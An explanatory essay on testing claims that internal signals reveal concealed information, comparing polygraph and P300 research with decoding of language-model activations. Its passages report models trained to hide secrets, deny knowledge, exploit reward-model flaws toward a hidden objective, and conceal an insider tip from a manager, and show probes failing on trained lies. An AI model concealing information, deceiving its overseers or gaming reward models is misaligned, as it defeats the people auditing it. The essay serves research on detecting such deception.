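# How to test a claim that an internal signal reveals concealed information

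## What a claim to read concealed information asserts

Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers have each built methods for finding out what a person or a machine knows but does not state. Researchers using these methods measure something inside the person or machine and infer the unstated content from it. The methods measure different things but have many of the same problems.

Suppose a murder suspect denies any knowledge of the crime. An examiner attaches electrodes to his fingers and names five weapons, one at a time. One of them is the murder weapon, which no newspaper has named. His skin conducts electricity slightly better after he hears that name than after the other four. This procedure is called the Concealed Information Test, and experiments have produced this pattern many times. *Deception research today*, which introduces a collection of articles on the subject, lists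 larger skin responses, suppressed breathing and a slower heartbeat when perpetrators encounter a crime-related item.

The other case comes from a language model. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 2 9B to give hints about the word "gold" without ever saying it. When asked for a clue, the model wrote that the word is both a metal and a color. The researchers converted the numbers computed at layer 32, partway through the network, into a ranking of words. "Gold" came first and "Sorry" second, with translations of "gold" into several languages further down. When the model declines to answer instead of hinting, the word is mostly missing from those numbers.

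In both cases, the *target* is the person or model under study. The *secret* is content that the target holds but either hides or merely leaves unstated. A *decoder* is any procedure that turns an internal signal into a guess about the secret. The examiner's rule "pick the item with the largest response" is a decoder, and so is the ranking of words.

### The signals

Skin conductance is how easily a small current passes between two electrodes on the skin. Sweat glands raise it within a few seconds of something catching a person's attention. Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024), in *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, told some of their 81 participants, but not the others, where a terrorist attack was to take place, then moved a dot across a map. Conductance rose as the dot passed the target location, but only in the informed participants. The rise shows that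 the location stood out to them, but not why it did.

The P300 is a brain response that scalp electrodes record as a positive swing in voltage, strongest over the parietal lobe toward the back of the head. *A comment on Farwell (2012)* places it between roughly 300 and 800 milliseconds after a stimulus. Rare stimuli that stand out from a regular sequence evoke it, and *Item Roles Explored in a Modified P300-Based CTP Concealed Information Test* notes that rarity strongly affects its size. A crime detail shown among many irrelevant ones stands out in this way only to someone who recognises it. The response does not depend on lying. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Signals Associated with Orienting Response and Arousal Inhibition*, asked participants either to conceal or to reveal a crime-related item, and an early part of the response was larger for that item under both instructions.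 The P300 also differs from the skin conductance response. Gamer and Berti (2012), in *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test*, tested twenty people a week after a mock crime and found that the P300 depended less than skin conductance on how deeply they had processed the details.

Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, which changes with nearby neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into blocks called voxels, typically more than two millimetres on a side, and records a value for each. To decode these values, researchers usually train a classifier on some of the recordings to separate two conditions, then test it on the rest (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017, *Decoding the Brain*). *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* proposes two uses in interrogation, checking whether a suspect finds a crime scene familiar and detecting the conflict between a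 truth and a lie. The evidence for individuals is weaker than the proposal suggests. According to *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, most studies found more prefrontal activity during deception or concealment, but these were group averages, and the results did not fully replicate even across similar experiments.

Activations are the lists of numbers that a neural network computes as it runs. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, and each layer produces one list per token. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $i$. Researchers can copy these numbers exactly, and they can also change them and run the model again, which they can rarely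 do with a brain. They have to choose which tokens and layers to read. Cywiński and colleagues read the "gold" model's activations at the markers that open the model's turn. They trained another model to act on the user's gender while denying that it knew the user's gender, and read its activations at first-person pronouns in the user's question, at layer 23.

### Three claims of increasing strength

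"The decoder read the secret" can mean several things. The weakest is a *correlation claim*, that the signal varies with the secret, so a decoder can guess the secret better than chance. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that this is easy to satisfy. On the most permissive notion of representation, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement.

A correlation can be real even when nobody knows what produces it. Ritchie and colleagues give the example of classifiers that use fMRI activity in the primary visual cortex to tell which way the lines in a grating slant. The columns of cells that code for slant are about as wide as a voxel or narrower, so the scan should blur them together. There are at least three competing explanations for why the classifiers still work, and two of them rely on quirks in how the cortex maps the visual field or responds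 to the edges of the picture. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that successful decoding is a poor guide to what the brain represents, even in a region that does represent the thing decoded.

The *privileged-information claim* is stronger. Li and colleagues call information privileged when it can be accessed by inspecting internal states but not through ordinary means such as prompting. The internal signal must therefore reveal something about the secret that the target's inputs and outputs do not. If a suspect blurts out "I never owned a knife" before anyone has mentioned one, the examiner has already learned about the weapon from the statement, and a rise in skin conductance adds little. This claim matters most to a safety auditor, because if a method recovers only what the transcript shows, the auditor could learn the same thing more easily by reading the transcript.

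The *use claim* is that the target holds the secret and that the secret, in the form the decoder finds, helps to produce what the target does. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding that require more than correlation for a pattern of activations to count as a representation. The model must use the information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) sets a similar condition for brains, where other regions must read out the information.

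Information can be present in a model's activations without affecting its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe (a small classifier trained to predict a label from activations) could recover the count from activations at the objects' positions, but swapping those activations for others did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the swap did change the answer, although probes could recover little about the count there. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a similar finding in human vision: researchers can decode an object's category from many brain regions, but only some of those regions predict how people categorise it.

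The three claims are not simply stronger and weaker versions of one another. The "gold" model has to use its word to write hints, but those hints may reveal the word, so the use claim can be true when the privileged-information claim is false. For some signals, the use claim hardly makes sense. Skin conductance is a by-product of recognition, and nobody supposes that it helps produce a suspect's denial. Saying that the suspect "holds" the knowledge is a claim about his memory, which skin conductance measures only indirectly.

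### Rival explanations of a successful decoding

Luck is the simplest rival explanation. A suspect who knows nothing will still react most strongly to one item, and on a list of five weapons that item will be the murder weapon about one time in five. Searching in many places makes a lucky success more likely. A researcher who tries twenty layers, each with an independent 5% risk of a false success, has a 64% chance of at least one. The result should be compared with the *chance level*, which is the score expected from a decoder that has no information about the secret. This level should be calculated for the whole search, not just for its best result.

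Leaks and confounds produce scores too high to be explained by luck. In a leak, the decoder gets the answer from somewhere other than the target, such as copies of the test examples in its training data. A confound is a feature that varies with the secret and lets the decoder succeed without reading the secret itself. For example, if the murder weapon is a firearm presented with four kitchen tools, it will stand out to innocent suspects too. Cywiński and colleagues report that in an earlier draft they trained the "gold" model without any unrelated conversation, which biased its activations toward the secret and made the decoding look unrealistically good. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work in which highly accurate probes had picked up the format of the task.

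A *control*, a rerun with one ingredient removed or replaced, tests for this. The examiner can ask people who know nothing of the crime about the same five weapons. Cywiński and colleagues took the same readings from Gemma before they taught it the word, and those readings did not help a second model guess it. This is evidence that the questions and the ranking method do not produce "gold" by themselves. The control would not have detected the tilt from training, because the original Gemma never had it.

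The information may also be visible from outside the model. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained twenty models, each with its own secret word, for a first version of the guessing game. A separate language model given only the hints named the right word 54.5% of the time. The top word in the ranking from the activations was right 16.5% of the time. Both figures are far above chance for a word picked from a thousand nouns, so comparing the activation ranking only with chance would have hidden that the other method did better. Showing this requires a *baseline*, the score of a method that gets everything except the internal signal. An *input-output baseline* uses only the target's inputs and outputs.

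The last rival explanation is that the decoder supplied the information from its own knowledge. This has become a pressing concern because some decoders are now language models. A *verbalizer* is a model that describes the activations of another model, the target, in words. Li and colleagues give the example of a text about a woman named Alice. When asked for Alice's country of origin, the verbalizer may find the country in the target's activations, or it may recover only her name and supply the country from its own memory. The second process is called *text inversion*, which means reconstructing the nearby text from the activations and reasoning from that. On six sets of factual questions, Llama 3 reached an average accuracy of 0.64 both when it worked from activations, after training to do so, and when it simply read the text. To rule out this explanation, researchers need questions on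 which the target's knowledge differs from the verbalizer's, so that the answer shows which model's knowledge it came from. The same doubt arises when a human examiner who knows the case file scores the chart by eye.

Ruling out luck, leaks and confounds is enough to establish the correlation claim. The privileged-information claim also needs the input-output baseline and the check on the decoder. The use claim needs an intervention. Hu and colleagues recommend selectively removing or changing the information and testing whether later computation or behaviour changes as expected. Functional MRI alone cannot provide this test. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* notes that the method is correlational and only records brain states alongside behaviour.

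### Five measures

In a hypothetical test, an examiner scores eight people, four of whom hold a secret. Each person's score is their response to the relevant item minus their average response to the other items, in arbitrary units. The four who hold the secret score 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the four who don't score 0, 2, 4 and 6. The examiner flags anyone who scores above 4.5.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
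|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | share of cases with the secret that the decoder flags | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| False-alarm rate | share of cases without the secret that the decoder flags | 1 of 4, or 25% |
| Accuracy | share of all cases that the decoder classifies correctly | 6 of 8, or 75% |
| AUC | probability that a random case with the secret scores above a random case without it | 13 of 16 pairs, or 0.81 |
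| Standardised effect size (*d*) | difference between the group averages, divided by the standard deviation within the groups | (6 − 3) / 2.58, or 1.16 |

The figures in the top three rows depend on the examiner's threshold. Raising it from 4.5 to 6.5 lowers the hit rate to 50% and the false-alarm rate to zero but leaves accuracy at 75%, so a court cannot tell from accuracy alone which kind of mistake to expect. Accuracy also depends on how many of the people tested hold the secret. If one in a hundred does, a decoder that always answers "no" is 99% accurate but never detects that person.

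AUC (area under the curve) and *d* do not depend on the threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. *Detecting concealed familiarity using eye movements* reports an AUC of 0.807 for telling displays that contained a familiar face from displays that did not, when participants tried to hide that they knew the face. When participants used countermeasures, the AUC was 0.571, with a confidence interval from 0.420 to 0.723, which includes chance. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* cites a meta-analysis of laboratory studies that found a *d* of 1.55 for skin conductance, 1.11 for breathing and 0.89 for heart rate. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, AUC equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a *d* of 1.55 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.86. A practitioner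 still has to pick a threshold before judging anyone, and *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* uses data from 80 people who recognised the relevant item and 72 who did not to help with that choice.

Every measure in the table except the hit rate needs cases without the secret, and studies do not always collect them. *Countering Countermeasures* ran a separate group of "innocents" to measure false alarms. *When Interference Helps* tested only people with guilty knowledge and estimated how the innocent would have scored. *Eye spy a liar* simulated an innocent group from its participants' responses to irrelevant items. Such a substitute assumes that an uninformed person would treat the relevant item like any other on the list, which would be false if the item stood out, as a firearm would among kitchen tools.

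## Plant a secret and keep the analyst blind to it

To check a decoder's guess, researchers need to know the right answer from an independent source. They call this answer the ground truth, and they have three ways to get it. They can plant the secret, by having volunteers commit a mock crime or by training a word into a model, as with the "gold" model. They can tell the target to think of something and assume that it does. Or they can test a real suspect and learn the truth later, usually from a confession.

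Planting a secret gives the most certain answer but is less realistic than using real cases, because a volunteer who gets caught loses a small reward, while a suspect may go to prison. In real cases, though, investigators often learn the truth in a way that makes the test look more accurate than it is.

### Why confessions flatter the polygraph

The most widely used polygraph procedure is the comparison question test, which is meant to detect lies rather than memories. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* describes how the examiner asks about the crime directly ("Did you rob the Mart last night?") and compares the bodily response with the response to questions about other misdeeds.

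Skeptical Inquirer (2005) recounts that a polygraph examiner told the Minnesota legislature in 1975 that he had given more than 20,000 tests and had "never been shown to have made a mistake". That may well have been true, but it proves very little about the test's accuracy, because an examiner's mistakes rarely come to light. When a guilty suspect fails, the examiner presses him, and if he confesses, the case is recorded as a success. When a guilty suspect passes, investigators seldom look further. An innocent suspect who fails almost never confesses, so that mistake stays hidden unless someone else turns out to be guilty.

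Suppose 100 guilty suspects take a test that works no better than a coin toss. Fifty fail, and 20 of those confess under questioning. The 50 who pass are sent home without questioning, so none of them confess. A researcher who keeps only the cases with a confession will find 20 guilty suspects, all of whom failed, and will report a hit rate of 100% when the true rate is 50%.

The remedy is evidence that does not depend on the test, such as DNA. For *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Academies committee found 194 separate studies and set six minimum criteria for considering them further. One was that the truth had been determined independently. Such evidence is rare in real investigations. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* counted only two published studies of that test's validity with real suspects.

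### Whether the secret exists when the decoder reads it

Telling the target to choose its own secret doesn't guarantee that there is one to detect. A researcher could tell a language model to think of a number and keep it to itself, read the activations, then ask for the number and score the decoder against the reply. But the model may not have chosen a number by the time of the reading.

A language model with fixed parameters computes its activations from the text so far. Randomness normally enters only when the software samples the next token. If the model's only reply is "DONE", every run has the same text at that point and therefore the same activations. If the model later answers "3" in one run and "7" in another, the difference arose after the activations were read, so no decoder could have found it in them.

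Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He showed each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. When he later asked which it had chosen, the answers spread across all ten. He then repeated the game with a line in the prompt stating that the secret choice was number 8. The models put about 99.9% of their answer probability on 8, so they can evidently retain a secret once they have one.

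In an earlier experiment, *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had one model secretly pick from ten numbers or ten named things while another asked yes/no questions. They asked the first model about its secret at several points, saw the answer change, and concluded that its belief had drifted. Shkolnikov saw answers change similarly when he had planted no choice, but hardly at all when he had planted one, so the simpler explanation is that the model had no settled belief to begin with.

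Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, approached the question through probability. They told models to think of a whole number from 1 to $n$, then asked in separate runs whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 runs per question. If the model picks a number $x$ before the question arrives and answers honestly, it says yes to $i$ exactly when $x = i$, and therefore

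$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{yes} \mid i) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(x = i) = 1.$$

For $n = 10$, seven of the 17 models scored zero, meaning they denied every number every time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.64. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, close to the right total, but it scored 2.18 with three numbers and 0.08 with twenty. A total near one is therefore necessary for a settled choice but doesn't prove that the model made one.

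A model can contradict itself even about an object it has been told, so self-contradiction is weaker evidence than it seems. In a second game, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about properties such as its size and weight. It contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average. When they told it the object at every step, it still contradicted itself, after about 68 questions, though more of its runs reached the end without a contradiction.

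*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that a model working only from the visible conversation cannot reliably play with a secret word that varies from game to game. Suppose the letters shown so far fit both "cake" and "name", and the player guesses K. The model, as host, must say yes if the word is "cake" and no if it is "name". But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the model's probabilities of replying yes and no are also the same, and it cannot be reliably right in both. A model that picked "cake" in every game could still play perfectly from the conversation alone, but a decoding experiment needs a secret that varies.

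The researchers also ran the game. After four turns they split each conversation into branches. In one branch they asked the model for its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. To pass, the model had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject four others that fitted equally well. Four models passed in 2% to 12% of games. When the researchers kept the models' private written reasoning from turn to turn, which chat interfaces normally discard, the range was 82% to 98%. An experimenter who wants a secret to decode should therefore put it in the prompt, in retained reasoning or in the model's weights, and check that it's there.

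### Inner speech, with and without a cue

Researchers can't inspect a person's whole brain state or replay it, so they rely on cues and on tasks that make certain thoughts likely. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) recorded from electrodes in the motor cortex of four people whose speech had been severely impaired by ALS or a stroke. Their results are harder to score when the researchers know less about what the participant was thinking.

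| Task | What the researchers knew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine saying one of seven words | The cued word | 72.6% correct in one participant; chance 14.3% |
| Imagine saying a sentence, 50-word vocabulary | The cued sentence | Word error rates of 14%, 24% and 33% in three participants |
| The same, 125,000-word vocabulary | The cued sentence | Word error rates from 26% to 54% in two participants |
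| Remember three arrows, no mention of inner speech | The arrows | All three positions above chance in one participant |
| Count coloured shapes, no mention of inner speech | That a count should rise | Decoded numbers rose during the trial in two participants |
| Think about a favourite film quote, or similar | Only the topic | More words than for "clear your mind", mostly gibberish |

The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the sentence. The first participant's rate was 72.6%, compared with 97.9% when the same person tried to say the words aloud.

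In the arrow task, the ground truth is the arrows, and words such as "up, right, up" have to be inferred from them. The signal could instead have reflected plans to move the joystick. Kunz and colleagues checked by showing a single arrow, which needs no rehearsal, and by showing the sequence as a line drawing, which people tend to remember as a picture. The decoder did no better than chance in either case. The signal was stronger when they told the participant to memorise the arrows verbally than with a visual strategy. A second participant showed a weaker effect, and only while moving. This is good evidence that some uninstructed inner speech reaches motor cortex, but it comes from very few people.

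When participants thought freely, the decoder occasionally produced plausible phrases. Kunz and colleagues declined to publish them because they could not tell whether the phrases matched what the participants were thinking.

### When a false statement is a lie

A lie is harder to plant than a word, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the target believes and is trying to do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

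A false answer may be a mistake or an accident of sampling. Shkolnikov gave his two models an equipment log and asked yes/no questions about it, recording the probability of each answer before sampling one. Where sampling could produce the false answer, about one reply in five was false, sometimes even though the model had rated the true answer as more likely.

The model's answer may also be a reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without considering what its owner believes. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably doing something similar. They suggest changing what the listener knows and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Shkolnikov ran a test of this kind in a simulated trading firm, where the model could conceal an insider tip from its manager. Gemma's preference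 for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not already know about the tip, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The listener's knowledge therefore mattered, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the question's wording. For Gemma, it was 59 points with one framing and 8 with the opposite.

Role-play is a more awkward case. MASK, a benchmark for honesty in language models, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and unwavering gaze, then assured the President that everything was safe. MASK would score this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think the model was writing fiction. When they asked Gemini who was likely to send such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

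Sometimes the prompt changes what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise. If it has accepted the claim, then "I am Qwen" is false but sincere, and a lie detector is correct not to flag it.

One workaround is to look for the belief in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of model organisms (models trained to have a hidden property) and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The researchers then trained 13 model organisms of their own and kept only replies whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested some of the beliefs on unfamiliar tasks. For example, a model that secretly believes the user is a woman should use feminine endings when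 it translates the user's words into French.

Probes did badly on these models. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so chance is 0.5. One activation probe's median fell from 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt to 0.52 on trained lies, and another's fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but the researchers had discarded cases where the reasoning didn't reveal the belief, which favoured this method. As with the polygraph's confession problem, verifying a hidden belief requires a method that can already detect it, so lies that no method detects never enter the test.

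### Blinding

The person reading the signal shouldn't know the secret. An analyst who knows that the word is "gold" may keep trying layers until "gold" appears, or accept "something valuable and metallic" as a hit. Blinding means withholding the answer from anyone who could influence the reading or the score until they have committed to a guess. In *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test*, the experimenter who ran the polygraph knew the design but not which information each examinee held, and sat in another room during the questions.

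The classic warning is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans succeeded only when he could see someone who knew the answer. Questioners made small movements when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped at that cue. Even honest questioners gave the answer away, because they didn't know they were moving.

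Marks, Treutlein and colleagues brought blinding to language models in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue whatever it believed would be rated highly by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They taught it a list of supposed flaws in those systems, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model also exploited flaws that the training had never rewarded it for exploiting, which is evidence that it had acquired a general objective rather than a set of separate habits.

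Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the training had worked. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking revealing behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders to break activations into more interpretable components.

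The game shows that people who start without the answer can find a planted objective, which is much stronger evidence than a demonstration by those who planted it. It is weaker evidence that activations reveal the objective, because a team can find it in the training documents without reading the model's internal state. The losing team lacked both the weights and the data, so comparing it with the other teams can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. All four teams investigated the same altered model, so the game could not show how often a team would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

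## Make chance follow from the questions: the Concealed Information Test

In the Concealed Information Test, unlike in the auditing game, the examiner can calculate the false-alarm rate before testing anyone, because the rate follows from how they write the questions.

*P300 in detecting concealed information and deception* (Rosenfeld, 2019) credits the psychologist David Lykken with inventing the test in 1959. Suppose the police suspect a man of murder. The examiner collects details that the killer would have noticed and the police have kept secret, such as the weapon, the room and the object stolen. He turns each detail into a multiple-choice question, with the true answer (the relevant item) among several alternatives that would seem just as likely to someone who wasn't there. He reads the items in random order because responses fade with repetition, which would favor an item that always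 came first. The suspect says no to every item. The examiner then checks which item in each question drew the largest response.

In Lykken's first experiment, some participants committed one or two mock crimes and others committed none. According to *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, he detected 88% of the guilty and misclassified none of the innocent.

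### Where the chance level comes from

An uninformed person may react most strongly to one weapon because he once cut himself with that kind of knife, but his reaction is unrelated to which item is correct. With $k$ equally plausible items, the correct one therefore draws his strongest response with probability $1/k$. This holds even if he is terrified, since fear of the test raises his responses to all the items.

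For an uninformed person, six questions of five items each give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ equally likely combinations of top items. The relevant item comes top in all six questions in one combination, in exactly five questions in $6 \times 4 = 24$ combinations, and in exactly four in $15 \times 4^2 = 240$. The chance of it coming top in four or more questions is therefore 265 in 15,625, or 1.7%.

The right-hand column below adds a hypothetical informed person, for whom the relevant item has a 70% chance of coming top in each question.

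| Flag anyone for whom the relevant item comes top in at least | Uninformed people flagged | Informed people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 questions | 9.9% | 93% |
| 4 of 6 | 1.7% | 74% |
| 5 of 6 | 0.16% | 42% |
| 6 of 6 | 0.006% | 12% |

The examiner picks a row before the test, which lets him set the risk of a false accusation in advance. *What's on your mind?* (2014), a review of the method, claims that he can set it very low. He can't set the hit rate this way, because it depends on what the culprit noticed and still remembers. *Current Research* reports that after one or two weeks people forget peripheral details, such as a picture on the wall, while central details, such as the weapon, can still produce large responses.

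The two published field studies, both from the Israeli police, fit this pattern. Their false-alarm rates were 2% and 5%, but the tests missed 42% and 20% of the guilty suspects. The examiners asked each suspect only about two questions. If each question had five items, an uninformed suspect would get a perfect score by chance one time in 25. The examiners also gave the test straight after another polygraph test, which may have weakened the suspects' responses. The Japanese police, who give about 5,000 of these tests a year, typically use five questions and present each one five times.

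Those repeats do not improve the odds the way new questions do. An innocent man with a private reason to react to the word "rope" may react to it all five times. *Decoding deception with the P300* (Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner, 2025) makes the same distinction between independent and repeated questions. Yet in 43 of the 54 experimental conditions it lists, researchers used just one question and showed its items many times.

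P300 researchers therefore usually calculate chance from the variation between presentations. Rosenfeld describes the standard procedure, called bootstrapping. A computer draws a random sample, with replacement, from one person's responses to the relevant item and another from the same person's responses to the irrelevant items, then compares the two averages. It repeats this 100 times. If the relevant item has the higher average in at least 90 of the 100 comparisons, the examiner classifies the person as informed.

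For an uninformed person, the expected number is 50. If only random noise separates the items, the number is about equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, so roughly one uninformed person in ten will reach 90. Some studies in Knappe and colleagues' tables report results for real uninformed groups, and in those studies the test cleared between 80% and 100% of the uninformed people. But bootstrapping accounts only for noise between presentations. If "rope" means something to an innocent man, more presentations make a false alarm more likely.

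The guarantee also requires the examiner to know the right answer. The Japanese police sometimes use a "searching" version to find out something they don't know, such as where a suspect hid a weapon. They list possible places and look for the largest response, but even a suspect who knows nothing will respond most strongly to one of them. Agreement between suspects is better evidence, because three uninformed people would all respond most strongly to the same one of five places only one time in 25.

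*Current Research* describes a 2011 experiment in which John Meixner and Rosenfeld instead compared each person's largest P300 with the second largest. They detected 10 of the 12 people who had planned a mock attack, flagged nobody who hadn't, and identified 21 of the 36 planned details. Nobody had tested the searching version the way the Japanese police use it.

### The laboratory evidence

Several meta-analyses have combined laboratory studies. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad pooled 80 studies of skin conductance in *The validity of psychophysiological detection of information with the Guilty Knowledge Test* (2003), which uses an older name for the same test. They found an average effect size of 1.55, and 2.09 for studies with mock crimes. In 2014 Meijer and colleagues compared four signals, and Knappe and colleagues have since updated the P300 figure. These last two meta-analyses report $d^*$, which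 is $d$ with a small downward correction for small samples. The table converts $d^*$ to AUC, assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Signal | Meta-analysis | $d^*$ | Equivalent AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Meijer and colleagues | 1.55 | 0.86 |
| Breathing | Meijer and colleagues | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| Heart rate | Meijer and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| P300 | Meijer and colleagues | 1.89 | 0.91 |
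| P300 | Knappe and colleagues | 1.59 | 0.87 |

These effects are large on average, but they vary widely between studies. Knappe and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 1.38 to 1.80 for their average. Their prediction interval, the range in which they expect the true effect in a new study to fall, is 0.31 to 2.87. This corresponds to AUCs from 0.59, barely better than guessing, to 0.98.

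Part of the difference comes from what the participants are hiding. In some studies they hide a detail of a mock crime, and in others something personal, such as their name or birthday. Knappe and colleagues found an average $d^*$ of 1.95 for personal items and 1.11 for mock crimes. Meijer and colleagues had already found that the P300 did better than skin conductance only with personal items. A police investigation resembles a mock crime more than a test of whether someone knows his own birthday, so the P300's higher overall average is a poor reason to prefer it for police work.

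The protocol matters too. In the older protocol, participants see the relevant item, irrelevant items and a "target" item that they must answer differently. Recognising the target also produces a P300, which may shrink the response to the relevant item. The newer Complex Trial Protocol moves the target decision to a separate step about a second later. Its average effect was 1.76, against 1.35 for the older protocol. Deliberate countermeasures can lower detection, and when Knappe and colleagues analysed the factors together, the newer protocol's clearest advantage was reducing this loss. The evidence that it also helps with personal items was weaker ($p = 0.09$). They estimate that, without countermeasures, it raises the effect for personal items from 1.75 to 2.35 and leaves the effect for mock crimes at about 1.25.

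Oddly, P300 studies with six or more questions did worse than those with fewer, averaging 0.89 compared with 1.76. This looks like a side effect of study design, since nine of the ten conditions with six or more questions used mock crimes. Once Knappe and colleagues allowed for the other factors, the number of questions explained nothing further.

Knappe and colleagues did not formally test for publication bias, which they list as a limitation. Effects tended to shrink over the years, though not quite significantly ($p = 0.08$), and the new average is lower than the one from 2014. *Current Research* also notes that 80% of the P300 studies in an early version of the 2014 analysis came from Rosenfeld's laboratory. This gives some reason to suspect, but doesn't prove, that failed studies went unpublished, so 1.59 may well be too high.

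### How the guarantee fails

Leaked details make an innocent person more likely to fail. Suppose a newspaper prints one of the six details and an innocent reader always reacts to it most strongly. He then needs only three chance hits on the other five questions to reach four, which raises his risk of failing from 1.7% to 5.8%. The risk is 18% with two leaked details and 49% with three. Interrogators can leak details as well. Rosenfeld raises this objection to a well-known P300 study of four students who had admitted to minor offences. They had already discussed the facts with parents and officials, so their brain responses may have reflected those conversations rather than memories of the offences.

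Researchers have tried to separate culprits from innocent people who have heard details of the crime. One idea was to ask "Did you kill him with a knife?" instead of "Was he killed with a knife?", so that an informed innocent could truthfully say no. According to *Current Research*, half of the informed innocents still failed the test in one experiment, and the new wording didn't help in a later one. In two other experiments, informed innocents responded like culprits when tested immediately. After a delay they responded less than culprits, because they had forgotten more of the details.

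Removing leaked questions is safer. The examiner can show the suspect all the items beforehand and ask which ones he has heard about. In one experiment, this preview did not make the test less valid. The examiner should then drop those questions and recalculate the odds for the rest. A guilty suspect can use the preview to explain away what he knows, so the police still need to record which details they have revealed and to whom.

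If the relevant item in every question is a little more striking than the others, an uninformed person might respond to it most strongly 40% of the time instead of 20%. His chance of doing so on at least four of six questions then rises from 1.7% to 18%, which makes a false alarm about ten times as likely.

To check whether the relevant item stands out, the examiner can show the questions to people who know nothing about the crime. If 50 of them guess the answer to a five-item question, about ten should pick the relevant item. If twenty or more pick it, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times, the examiner should replace some of the alternatives. Recording these people's physiological responses is a stricter check, since an item may startle people who would never have guessed it. In an experiment, the researcher can also choose at random which item each participant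 will steal. An object that stands out is then the relevant item for some participants and an irrelevant one for others.

*Simulated uninformed people.* Many researchers test only informed participants. In the first full P300 studies, students pretended to steal one of ten objects from a lunch box, and the test detected nine students out of ten. Rosenfeld acknowledges that the studies had no uninformed participants, so they could not measure false alarms. Knappe and colleagues list no uninformed group for 23 of their 54 conditions.

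Researchers often fill the gap with random numbers. For a test with seven items, a computer simulates a person by drawing seven numbers from a bell curve, treating one as the response to the relevant item and calculating how far it lies from the average of all seven. It simulates one person for each real participant. The computer draws every number the same way, so the simulation can't reveal an item that stands out on the real list.

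It may also get the spread of scores wrong. Lukács and Specker (2020), in *Dispersion matters*, studied a version of the test that measures how much longer people take to respond to the relevant item. They found only 11 studies out of 24 with original data from uninformed people. If scores follow bell curves with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ for informed and uninformed people, then

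$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2}}\right).$$

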